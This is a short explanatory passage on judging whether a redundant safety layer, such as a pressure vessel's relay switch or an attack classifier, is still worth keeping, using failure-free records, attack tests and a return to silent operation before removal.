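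A long record without a useful action is much weaker evidence, because even a good backup may rarely be needed. The pressure vessel needs its relay switch only about once in 1,000 years. Engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a useful action to be 95% confident that the switch is useful less often than that. They could get this record from 100 similar vessels in 30 years.

Tests with thousands of attacks can provide evidence much faster. If a classifier catches none of 7,000 attacks that the other layers miss, engineers can be 95% confident that it would catch fewer than about 1 in 2,300 similar ones. But future attackers may use different methods. The classifier may also catch nothing because attackers avoid the methods it stops, and they could return to those methods once the company removes it.

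A company can reduce this risk by first raising the layer's threshold or returning it to silent operation. It can then check whether the layer still detects real hazards that the others miss, and reconnect it if necessary. Silent operation may not remove all the harm from physical equipment. Disconnecting the relay switch would stop its false trips, but the fitting for its temperature sensor could still leak until engineers removed the sensor and sealed the opening.
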